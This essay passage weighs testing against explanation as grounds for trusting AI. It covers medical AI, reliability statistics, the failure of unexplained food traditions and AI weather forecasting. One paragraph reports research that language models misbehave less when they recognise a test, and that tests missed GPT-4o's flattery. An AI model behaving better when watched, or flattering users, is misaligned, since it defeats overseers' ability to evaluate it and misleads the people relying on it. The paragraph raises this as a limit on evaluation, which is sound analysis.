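The last question can have a numerical answer. Suppose an opaque model makes mistakes in 6 percent of cases and a more transparent one in 8 percent. If people catch a share c of the transparent model's mistakes by reading its explanations, and none of the opaque model's, the transparent one is safer only when

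8 × (1 − c) < 6

They would have to catch more than a quarter of its mistakes without overruling it when it was right. Some of the experiments on oversight found no such benefit, so the House of Lords committee needed evidence that explanations would make up for the accuracy it was willing to give up.

By this test, it is fair to require a lender to name the factors that actually led to a refusal. The applicant needs them to object, testing can't tell her what is wrong in her own file, and the US rule applies to loan officers as well as models. Rejecting a scan-reading model only because it can't explain itself is a double standard if it has made fewer mistakes than radiologists on the same kinds of patients, since doctors already prescribe medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts and computers can reasonably demand more insight into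 the agent's workings than into an employee's mind, and a fluent account from the agent would not meet that demand. The agent may fail in ways that no employee would, and tests can't cover everything it might do.

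## How much trust can testing earn without an explanation?

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't certain why it steadies moods. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists only partly understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Doctors trust both because they have seen how patients respond to them. If patients' responses are enough to justify trusting a drug, test results might also be enough to justify trusting an AI model.

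### Medicines and models

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that testing can justify trust in a system even when nobody can explain how it works. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so doctors' explanations are often wrong, but a well-run trial can show whether a treatment helps. London adds that faith in explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. He would approve an opaque AI system only for the tasks on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. *Lost in digitalization* calls this reasoning the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

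Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They largely side with London, who defends practices that have evidence but no explanation. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, and they note that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines have no direct evidence behind them. The guideline figure supports London less well, because many of those recommendations may have neither evidence nor an explanation.

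Drug trials have advantages that AI trials often lack. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should otherwise be much alike. Pharmacy tablets contain the same compound at the same dose as those in the trial, and human bodies change very little from one decade to the next. Researchers can run randomised trials of AI too, and London wants them to. But Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the results may not hold even at another hospital in the same city, and mentions an eye-disease model that could not grade many images from a badly lit hospital in Thailand. A developer may also update a model after the trial.

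Blackman and Veerapen argue that a model's poor performance at a new hospital comes from its training data, and that an explanation wouldn't fix it. They are right, but the hospital then has to test the model on its own patients and repeat the test after each update, which is much more work than reading a drug's label.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to the comparison with lithium for a different reason. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it, and she can look up whether the trials included people like him. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts affected the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data. This would help her recognise an unusual patient, but she still wouldn't know whether the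 model had ignored his kidney disease.

Doctors don't treat all their tools like drugs. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also think testing and explanation can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before running one. London could accept that, since he opposes only a rule that every medical AI system must be explainable.

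### What a clean record shows

Suppose a hospital tries a model on 3,000 patients and finds no dangerous errors. If each trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the failure rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

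p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1 percent. At that rate, the model would fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. That is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would have a 74 percent chance of passing the hospital's test, and would then fail about 1,000 times in those 10 million uses. The hospital would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

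After a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would have to reach about 4,700 trials without a second failure to get back to 0.1 percent. The rule also applies to each group of patients separately. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients would be 3/60, or 5 percent.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced this problem with software long before hospitals did with AI. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They doubt anyone could show that complex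 software met the requirement.

Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Using Bayes' rule, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours without one:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run without failure for some length of time, the probability that it will run for the same length of time again without failure is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion more, the observer would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

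Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years for a single copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running together.

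Engineers can repair the faults they find, but common faults tend to appear first, so each repair improves reliability less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need a new failure-free run for strong evidence that it hasn't. The same applies when a developer retrains a model.

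A good history with similar products adds some confidence, but not much. If all n systems a company has built with a method were safe enough, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next system will be safe enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten such systems, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be safe enough.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in normal use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their example. Testers can also run language models quickly. With 1,000 copies and 10 seconds per trial, they can finish 3 million trials in a little over eight hours.

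Somebody still has to judge the results. A person who spent one minute on each of 3 million answers would need about 25 working years, and a program that judged them faster would make its own mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible, and that doubts about the test set-up and the judging of results had therefore become more important. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

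To establish a bound of one in a billion, the 1,000 copies would have to run for almost a year. Failures this rare still matter in a widely used model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models (2026)* warns that events testers would almost never see will occur with some regularity after release. A model that gave a billion answers a day would produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day.

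Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the failures. One is to divide a rare event into steps that are less rare, an approach that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* uses for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Suppose that one case in 100 reaches a first warning level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in the failure. The overall probability is

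0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Testers can estimate each step from a few thousand cases, although they would hardly ever see the whole sequence by chance.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a model's internal values to judge which partly written answers are more likely to lead to the failure being tested for. Their method uses more of its samples to continue those answers, and gives each continuation less weight so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. The result also shows that information from inside a network can improve a test even if nobody can turn that information into an explanation.

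Both methods require testers to decide in advance which failure to look for, so neither can estimate the risk of a failure nobody has imagined.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three applies to future use only if the trials resemble that use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at the other. A hospital that tests a model on clear scans from its newest machine learns little about how the model will perform on blurred scans from an old one.

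The trials also have to be independent. If testers produce 3,000 questions by rewording 30, the model may get all the versions of a question right for the same reason, and the bound could be closer to 3/30 than to 3/3,000. Dependence also makes a second system less useful as protection. If two models each miss one dangerous case in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same case only once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the two models tend to fail on the same cases, the second may catch almost nothing that the first misses.

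Testers also have to notice the failures. If they notice only a share d of them, the bound after n apparently clean trials becomes

3 / (d × n)

If testers notice only one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials is 0.5 percent instead of 0.1. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises that when a drug is reported to have had no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. OpenAI's automated tests, for example, missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it.

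Finally, the system must not behave differently during tests. Language models can sometimes recognise a test, and researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models misbehaved less when they recognised one. Manioc bread, by contrast, contains the same amount of cyanide whether or not Dufour is measuring it. If a model behaves well only in tests, even 3 million clean trials put no upper limit on its failure rate in use. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work or inspect random samples of real use, but more trials of the same kind won't solve the problem.

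### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes people can avoid all these assumptions by checking the answer itself, whether it came from a mathematician, a network or a guess. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities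 certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Mathematicians therefore don't need to know how Claude found the proof or how often it makes mistakes, but they do need to trust the checking software and make sure that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had already added that statement to Lean's mathematical library, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had to let Claude define the problem it was solving.

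The same approach has worked for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its solution entirely in Lean. A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians may still have no explanation they can follow. Even so, they can be more certain of the theorem than a doctor can be of an answer she understands.

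Proofs are less conclusive outside mathematics. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof about software applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Amazon's engineers deal with part of this gap in Cedar, a language for rules about who may use which data. They prove security properties of a model of Cedar in Lean. Because the proof covers the model, they also run the model and the software that customers use on the same inputs to check whether the two agree.

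Most decisions don't allow even this much, because nobody can state exactly what would make the answer right. No formula defines a good treatment for a particular patient. The outcome may also come too late or never. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Chan would still let doctors use opaque AI as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its suggestions themselves, much as a writer checks a spellchecker's corrections. This works well when the AI suggests a rare disease that a blood test can confirm, but less well for the systems doctors might want most, which find patterns in data that no doctor can see. When doctors can't confirm the suggestions, Chan would allow opaque AI mainly for patients so ill that they have little to lose.

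### A choice between two methods

Suppose a hospital has two ways to set the dose of a drug. One is a formula that its doctors understand, which gives a somewhat wrong dose to 5 percent of patients. The other is a model that nobody can explain, which does so for only 3 percent. Each mistake costs €1,000 in extra care. Counting only these ordinary mistakes, the formula costs an average of €50 per patient and the model €30.

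The doctors can also work out the largest dose that the formula could ever give, and it isn't dangerous. They can't do this for the model, so they have to rely on its 3,000 trials without a dangerous overdose. If q is the probability of such an overdose and L is the loss it would cause, the model is cheaper on average only when

30 + q × L < 50

so q × L has to be less than €20. Using the upper bound of 3/n for q, the hospital needs more than 3L/20 clean trials before it can prefer the model:

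| Loss from one dangerous overdose | Average cost of the formula | Average cost of the model at the bound after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to prefer the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €50 | €40 | 1,500 |
| €1 million | €50 | €1,030 | 150,000 |
| €1 billion | €50 | about €1 million | 150 million |

If an overdose leads to a few extra days in hospital, at a cost of €10,000, the hospital already has enough evidence to choose the model. If it causes a death, which the hospital values at €1 million, the formula is the better choice even though it makes more mistakes. A fault that could reach every hospital in the country at once might cause a loss of €1 billion. An average may also be too lenient a test for a loss that large, because the hospital could not survive even one.

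The upper bound is a cautious figure. Someone who started with no idea of the failure rate could instead use Littlewood and Strigini's (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next patient is not overdosed, which puts the chance of an overdose at about one in 3,000. At a loss of €1 million per overdose, the model would then cost about €363 per patient, and the formula would still cost less.

The doctors have more reason to trust the formula here because understanding it lets them rule out a dangerous dose, which no practical number of trials could do for the model. This advantage depends on the explanation being correct. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies also had an explanation, and its errors harmed their patients.

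The hospital could also make the worst loss smaller. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear power guidelines barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The hospital could similarly install a simple, separate device that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. If the device works and the worst overdose it allows would cost €10,000, the 3,000 clean trials are enough to justify using the model.

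## What happens to unexplained traditions when circumstances change?

A tradition's track record comes from past conditions, just as the hospital's 3,000 clean trials came from particular patients. When conditions change, people who know only the routine may see no sign that anything is wrong. Large numbers of people have fallen ill this way after relying on two crops from the Americas, manioc (usually called cassava in Africa) and maize.

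### Cassava and konzo

Konzo is a disease that suddenly and permanently cripples the legs. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports that it mainly affects women of childbearing age and children over three. It usually develops within a week, after several weeks of living on bitter cassava that still contains a lot of cyanide. A shortage of protein makes it more likely, because the body needs sulphur from protein to make cyanide harmless, and cassava roots supply very little. Doctors had reported 6,788 cases in Africa by 2009, and unofficial reports put the number in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. Researchers still don't know exactly how the poison damages the nerves, and they have found no similar damage from other sources of cyanide.

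More than 1,100 people developed konzo during a severe drought in northern Mozambique in 1981, according to *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* by Bradbury, Cliff and colleagues. Cassava survives drought better than other crops, so people in the affected area ate almost nothing else. Families had a processing method that made the roots safe, but they cut it short because they were hungry and had no other food.

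The full method can also fail in a drought, because cassava plants that lack water produce more cyanide, sometimes so much that the usual processing leaves dangerous amounts behind. Suppose a routine removes 95 percent of the cyanide. A root with 200 milligrams per kilogram ends up with 10, the international safety limit for cassava flour. If a drought doubles the root's cyanide to 400, the same routine leaves 20. The cook would not know from past harvests that her usual routine is no longer enough.

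The disease was not much of a warning either, because people blamed other causes. Health officials in Mozambique at first suspected a virus. In the Congo, "konzo" had been the name of a charm hunters used to weaken animals' legs, and people thought someone who developed the disease had misused it. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* describes how the Mozambican health ministry sent nurses and sanitary workers to look for cases. In one village, 34 of every 1,000 people had become ill.

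War had the same effect as drought in the Mozambican district of Mogincual. ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique* reports that women there normally dried cassava in the sun for one to three weeks and then stored it. During the fighting, farmers turned to bitter varieties because they grew fast and monkeys and wild pigs left them alone. By 1993, hungry families were often peeling, pounding, drying and eating the roots on the same day. The konzo epidemic lasted for the final year of the war and the first year of peace.

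*Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, reports that women in the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. In 1975, a new highway to the capital, Kinshasa, brought traders with lorries. Well-soaked roots broke up on the journey, so the traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights. Women in a hurry to earn money then cut this to one or two, and 58 percent of the 50 women interviewed said they took short cuts to sell more. In the dry season, most families also ate the roots they had prepared for sale.

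The traders' customers in the city reported no poisoning, perhaps because some of the poison continued to break down during transport and storage. Sales therefore gave the women little reason to think anything was wrong with their product, at least until some traders began refusing short-soaked roots because of their poor quality.

The neighbouring region of Bas-Zaire had supplied Kinshasa with cassava for decades without any known konzo. Women there treated four nights of soaking as the absolute minimum. None of the women interviewed in Bandundu mentioned a minimum, and they mostly judged by whether some of the roots were floating. The unexplained four-night rule may not be what protected Bas-Zaire, because people there were also less poor and their main food was a steamed cassava paste that can be made only from soft, well-soaked roots. Cooks would have noticed at once if they had skipped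 the wait, as would the Tukanoan women who wanted good bread.

Once women in Bandundu began to take shortcuts, they couldn't tell how dangerous each one was. Banea and colleagues had two local women try three of them and then measured the cyanide in the flour. It was 26 milligrams per kilogram when the roots were soaked for one night, pounded and dried for a few hours, but 185 when they were soaked for two nights before similar treatment. A cook who soaked the roots for an extra night to be safer could therefore have made her flour seven times as toxic. The longer soaking had made the roots softer, so the pounded pieces dried faster, and the poison stopped breaking down once they were dry.

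These women knew that short-soaked roots could cause vomiting, diarrhoea and dizziness within hours, but they accepted the risk because they needed money. Others have had even less choice. Pulitzer Center's *Poverty Plus a Poisonous Plant Blamed for Paralysis in Rural Africa* (2017) quotes Marie Kavumbu, a Congolese mother with several disabled sons, who knew that cassava had caused their condition. Neighbours gave the family unsoaked roots every few days, and after two days without food they could not wait to soak them. A man from another part of the country said that nobody there had known the roots were dangerous.

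Cassava processing can also be adequate only when people eat other food with it. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries in which there was almost no konzo among people of the same ethnic group who lived 5 kilometres from the affected villages. These people lived near the sea, a large lake, a forest or a town, and ate more protein. A family that moved inland or lost its supply of fish could become ill even if it prepared cassava as before.

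Short cuts in processing cassava don't explain every outbreak of konzo. In 1996, health workers in the Kahemba area of the Congo reported what they thought was polio. Bonmarin, Nunga and Perea (2002) surveyed the area and found 237 people with konzo, 101 of whom had developed it that year. Every village processed cassava the same way, and the method had not changed. The researchers could not fully explain the rise. Poorer diets or more toxic roots might have caused it, but the survey did not establish either.

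### Maize without lime

Indigenous peoples in Mexico and Central America traditionally cook maize in water with lime, a mineral powder, or with wood ash. They leave it to steep overnight, rinse it and grind it into dough. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* explains that this softens the kernels and loosens their skins, which any cook can see. The alkaline lime or ash also releases niacin, or vitamin B3, which maize contains in a chemically bound form that people can't digest. Cooks can't see this effect. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which alkaline treatment released between 8 and 65 percent of the niacin.

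Spanish sailors brought maize home in about 1530, according to *Pellagra*, a history of the disease that followed. Spanish farmers were growing it on a large scale by the second half of the 1500s, and it had reached Italy by the mid-1600s. The people who introduced the crop did not bring the treatment with it, so European cooks never learned it. They prepared maize with their existing methods, which had worked well for centuries with cereals that provided enough niacin but did not work with maize.

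People who lived mostly on maize developed pellagra, which causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia and can be fatal. It became widespread in southern Europe during the eighteenth century. Doctors first blamed sunlight because the skin became inflamed where the sun reached it. In the American South, where an epidemic began in 1906, many thought it was an infection, until the physician Joseph Goldberger's trials provided evidence that diet was the cause.

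Like lime, protein can protect maize eaters from pellagra, because the body can make niacin from tryptophan, a component of protein. *Tryptophan Metabolism* notes that a poor diet therefore causes pellagra only when it lacks both niacin and tryptophan. This helps explain why the disease rose and fell in the American South without any change in how people cooked maize. Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017) argue in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* that cotton had displaced local food. When the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, arrived in an area, pellagra declined there. Millers later added niacin to flour, which reduced the disease further. So a family could have eaten maize safely for years and become ill only after farmers planted cotton in the fields that had supplied its other food.

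Maize also displaced more nutritious crops in parts of Africa. In *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, a doctor recalls treating pellagra in south-west Tanzania in the late 1970s. Injections of B vitamins cured his patients within days, but many returned with the same symptoms a year later, at the end of the dry season, when their villages had only stored maize left. Because the illness came and went with the seasons while people's cooking stayed the same, they were unlikely to suspect the cooking. Alkaline treatment is still not widely known in Africa, according to *Developing an Acceptable Nixtamalised Maize Product for South African Consumers*.

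### Advice that goes out of date

If the people who carried maize across the Atlantic had known about niacin, they could have warned others to use lime or eat more protein. But knowledge of causes can go out of date too. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) tested which kinds of advice survive in stable and changing worlds.

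In one experiment, 1,093 people played an online fishing game in 12 separate "microcultures", each made up of six generations of about 15 people. Players chose between baits, each of which caught one kind of fish 90 percent of the time and another kind 10 percent of the time. One kind of fish was worth more than the other. The baits swapped fish after every generation in half the microcultures and kept catching the same fish in the rest.

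Players in the first generation received a message that recommended either the best bait or the best fish. They fished 12 times and could then edit the message for someone in the next generation. The more often a player had chosen the right bait, the more likely the program was to pass on that player's message. Players didn't know this, and the market prices they saw didn't help them tell which bait was better. They also weren't told that the baits might change. So if the advice adapted to a changing world, it would be because useful messages survived, not because players had planned for change.

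In the stable microcultures, 95.5 percent of the final generation's messages named a bait and 23.6 percent named a fish. In the changing ones, 78.7 percent named a fish. This was a sensible adaptation, because the valuable fish stayed the same while the bait that caught it changed.

Yet 79.8 percent of the final messages in the changing microcultures also mentioned a bait. Most of these messages described which bait caught which fish rather than just recommending one. For example, one player wrote that Zigu bait "seems to consistently catch Addish fish". The player was right, since the baits never changed during a player's turn, but they had swapped by the time the next player read the message. A reader who trusted it would catch Addish fish only 10 percent of the time, while someone who knew only that Addish fish were valuable could try both baits and soon find the right one.

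The stale advice may explain why performance did not measurably improve in the changing microcultures. The odds of choosing the right bait rose there by an estimated 3 percent per generation, which could easily have been chance. The odds rose by about 8.5 percent per generation in the stable microcultures, but the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the stable microcultures improved faster.

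The players knew that a bait caught a fish but not why, so they couldn't say when it would stop working. Knowing why something works can remain useful when circumstances change. For example, researchers who understood how cassava releases cyanide designed a simple method of wetting the flour that greatly reduces the cyanide left in it, and villagers in Mozambique and Tanzania accepted the method in trials.

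### When too few people check

Players in the fishing game could discover that a bait was bad within a few casts by trying the other one. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of what happens when some people check in this way and others only copy.

In each generation, the world changes with probability u, and whatever people did before becomes wrong. A share p of the population copies someone from the previous generation at random. The others find the right behaviour for themselves, which always succeeds but costs effort. A copier is right only if the world has not changed and the person copied was right. That person was either a learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. In the long run, then,

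q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

If the world changes in one generation out of ten on average, u is 0.1, and the results are as follows:

| Share who copy (p) | Copiers who are right (q) | Whole population who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | about 80% | about 89% |
| 0.9 | about 47% | about 53% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The more people copy, the longer a population takes to recover from a change. All the copiers are wrong in the generation when the world changes. Most people are right again in the next generation if 56 percent copy, but not until the seventh generation if 90 percent do, and by then another change may have come. If everyone copies, nobody discovers the new behaviour, however accurately they copy.

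Surprisingly, the model also shows that copying can spread without benefiting the population. Suppose being right is worth 1 and finding out for oneself takes away 0.2, so a learner ends up with 0.8. When copiers are rare, they do better than this because they are right up to 90 percent of the time and avoid the 0.2 loss. Copying therefore spreads until copiers also average 0.8, when they make up about 56 percent of the population. Everyone then averages the same as if nobody had ever copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox, and it is awkward for Henrich's view that humans owe their success to what they inherit from one another.

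The main reply is that people copy selectively. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who had helped to found the study of cultural evolution, showed in 1995 that copying can raise a population's average success if it lets people learn for themselves only when that is worthwhile. A person might copy first, see whether the behaviour works, and look for a new one only if it fails. If everybody does this, and checking is free and accurate, everyone ends up right. They pay the cost of learning only when the world has changed, so on average they get

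1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98

which is far better than 0.8. This does escape the paradox, and it is a realistic description of how a hunter might treat a new bow.

Selective copying works much less well when people can't tell that a practice has failed. If selective copiers notice only one failure in ten, about 53 percent of them end up right, the same as in a population where nine people in ten copy blindly, because people who don't notice a failure have no reason to learn. A mother whose child has pellagra knows something is wrong, but if she blames the sun, she has no reason to change how she cooks.

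Henrich says humans tend to copy healthy and successful people, but this kind of selective copying can also go wrong. In Bandundu, a woman who sold a lot of short-soaked cassava may well have looked more successful than her neighbours. If so, copying her would have spread the short cut.

Rogers' model is much simpler than life. A real change usually leaves part of a routine useful, and real learners are often wrong.

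### Four kinds of failure

A tradition can go wrong in four ways when circumstances change, and each shows up in a different kind of check.

| Failure | What happens | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent expiry | People do what they always did, but it no longer solves the problem | The usual cassava processing after a drought has made the roots more toxic | Measuring the result again, such as the cyanide left in the flour |
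| Lost precondition | The practice depended on something else, which has disappeared | A diet of cassava or maize after people lose their fish, meat or other protein | Comparing people who still have it with people who don't |
| Dropped step | People leave out a necessary step, or adopt the practice without it | Shorter soaking in Bandundu; maize without lime in Europe | Comparing what people do with the full routine |
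| Too few people checking | Almost everyone copies, so mistakes last for generations | Rogers' model with 90 percent copying | Finding out who still tests the practice, before anything goes wrong |

Several of these changes can happen together. In Mozambique in 1981, the drought took away other foods, forced families to hurry the processing, and probably made the roots more toxic.

Knowing the reason for a practice helps most with silent expiry and lost preconditions, because it tells people which changes to watch for. It helps least when people drop a step because they are starving. People who don't know the reason can still avoid dropping a step by keeping to the routine. For places such as Bandundu, Banea and colleagues thought the right advice might be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods". They expected prevention to be harder where bitter cassava was new, because people there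 had no traditional method to follow. Even in Bandundu, the advice would not be enough if a drought made the roots more toxic than any the grandmothers had processed.

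## Do unexplained AI policies fail in the same ways?

An AI model, like a cassava routine, can stop working when circumstances change, and its users may not notice. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a behaviour was learned and those in which it is used. Weather forecasting is the best place to study this because AI forecasts are in official use every day and forecasters can soon compare them with the actual weather.

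### Forecasting without physics

A conventional forecast is a simulation. It starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. Most AI forecasts start from the same kind of estimate, but a network trained on decades of past weather replaces the equations. One such model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services. From the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, it produces the state six hours ahead:

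x(t + 6h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6h))

It then feeds the result back in and repeats the step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The function f is a very large set of weights, and nobody can read a rule about the weather from them.

ECMWF put this model into operation in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts whose differences indicate how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that both versions outperform their physics-based counterparts on most measures, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere.

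AI has also predicted hurricanes well. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the center's own forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from two to five days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model was again the most accurate at predicting storm paths. That October, it correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

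### Weather beyond the record

These results are averages over mostly familiar weather. Weather more extreme than anything in the training data is the closest counterpart to a drought in which the usual cassava processing fails. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

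Most of the AI models tested beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast across all weather, but on record-breaking weather the physics-based forecast beat all of them at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

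In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the cause by training one AI model, FourCastNet, on several versions of the past weather record. From one version they removed all samples in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. These were roughly the samples with storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept those storms. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

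The models trained on full or randomly reduced data forecast these storms fairly well. The model trained without strong storms hardly ever predicted pressures below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast began, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. It scored about as well as the other models on global weather, weaker storms and storm paths, so its ordinary track record did not reveal the problem.

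Learning from similar storms elsewhere helped. Models trained without one ocean basin's strong tropical cyclones did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms than the model trained without strong tropical cyclones from any basin. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process. Whether a storm is unfamiliar to a model therefore depends on how the storm works as well as on its pressure.

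### Has the gap narrowed?

For record heat, newer models have closed the gap, and part of it may have come from the way researchers measured it. Many AI models learn by minimising squared error, which rewards them for forecasting the average of what might happen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70 percent chance of 34°C, and the local record is 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is

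0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 34 = 35.8°C

which is below the record even though a record is quite likely. A physics-based simulation produces one possible outcome, such as 40°C or 34°C. If researchers look only at days when the record fell, they favour a method that sometimes forecasts 40°C, and they don't count the days when it did so wrongly.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts for 2022. Of the heat records that year, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was only 9 to 17 percent. They also compared the probabilities with what happened, using the Brier score

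(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score for records was 24 percent better than that of the physics-based ensemble.

A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16 percent, about as low as the AI models'. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, while WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number.

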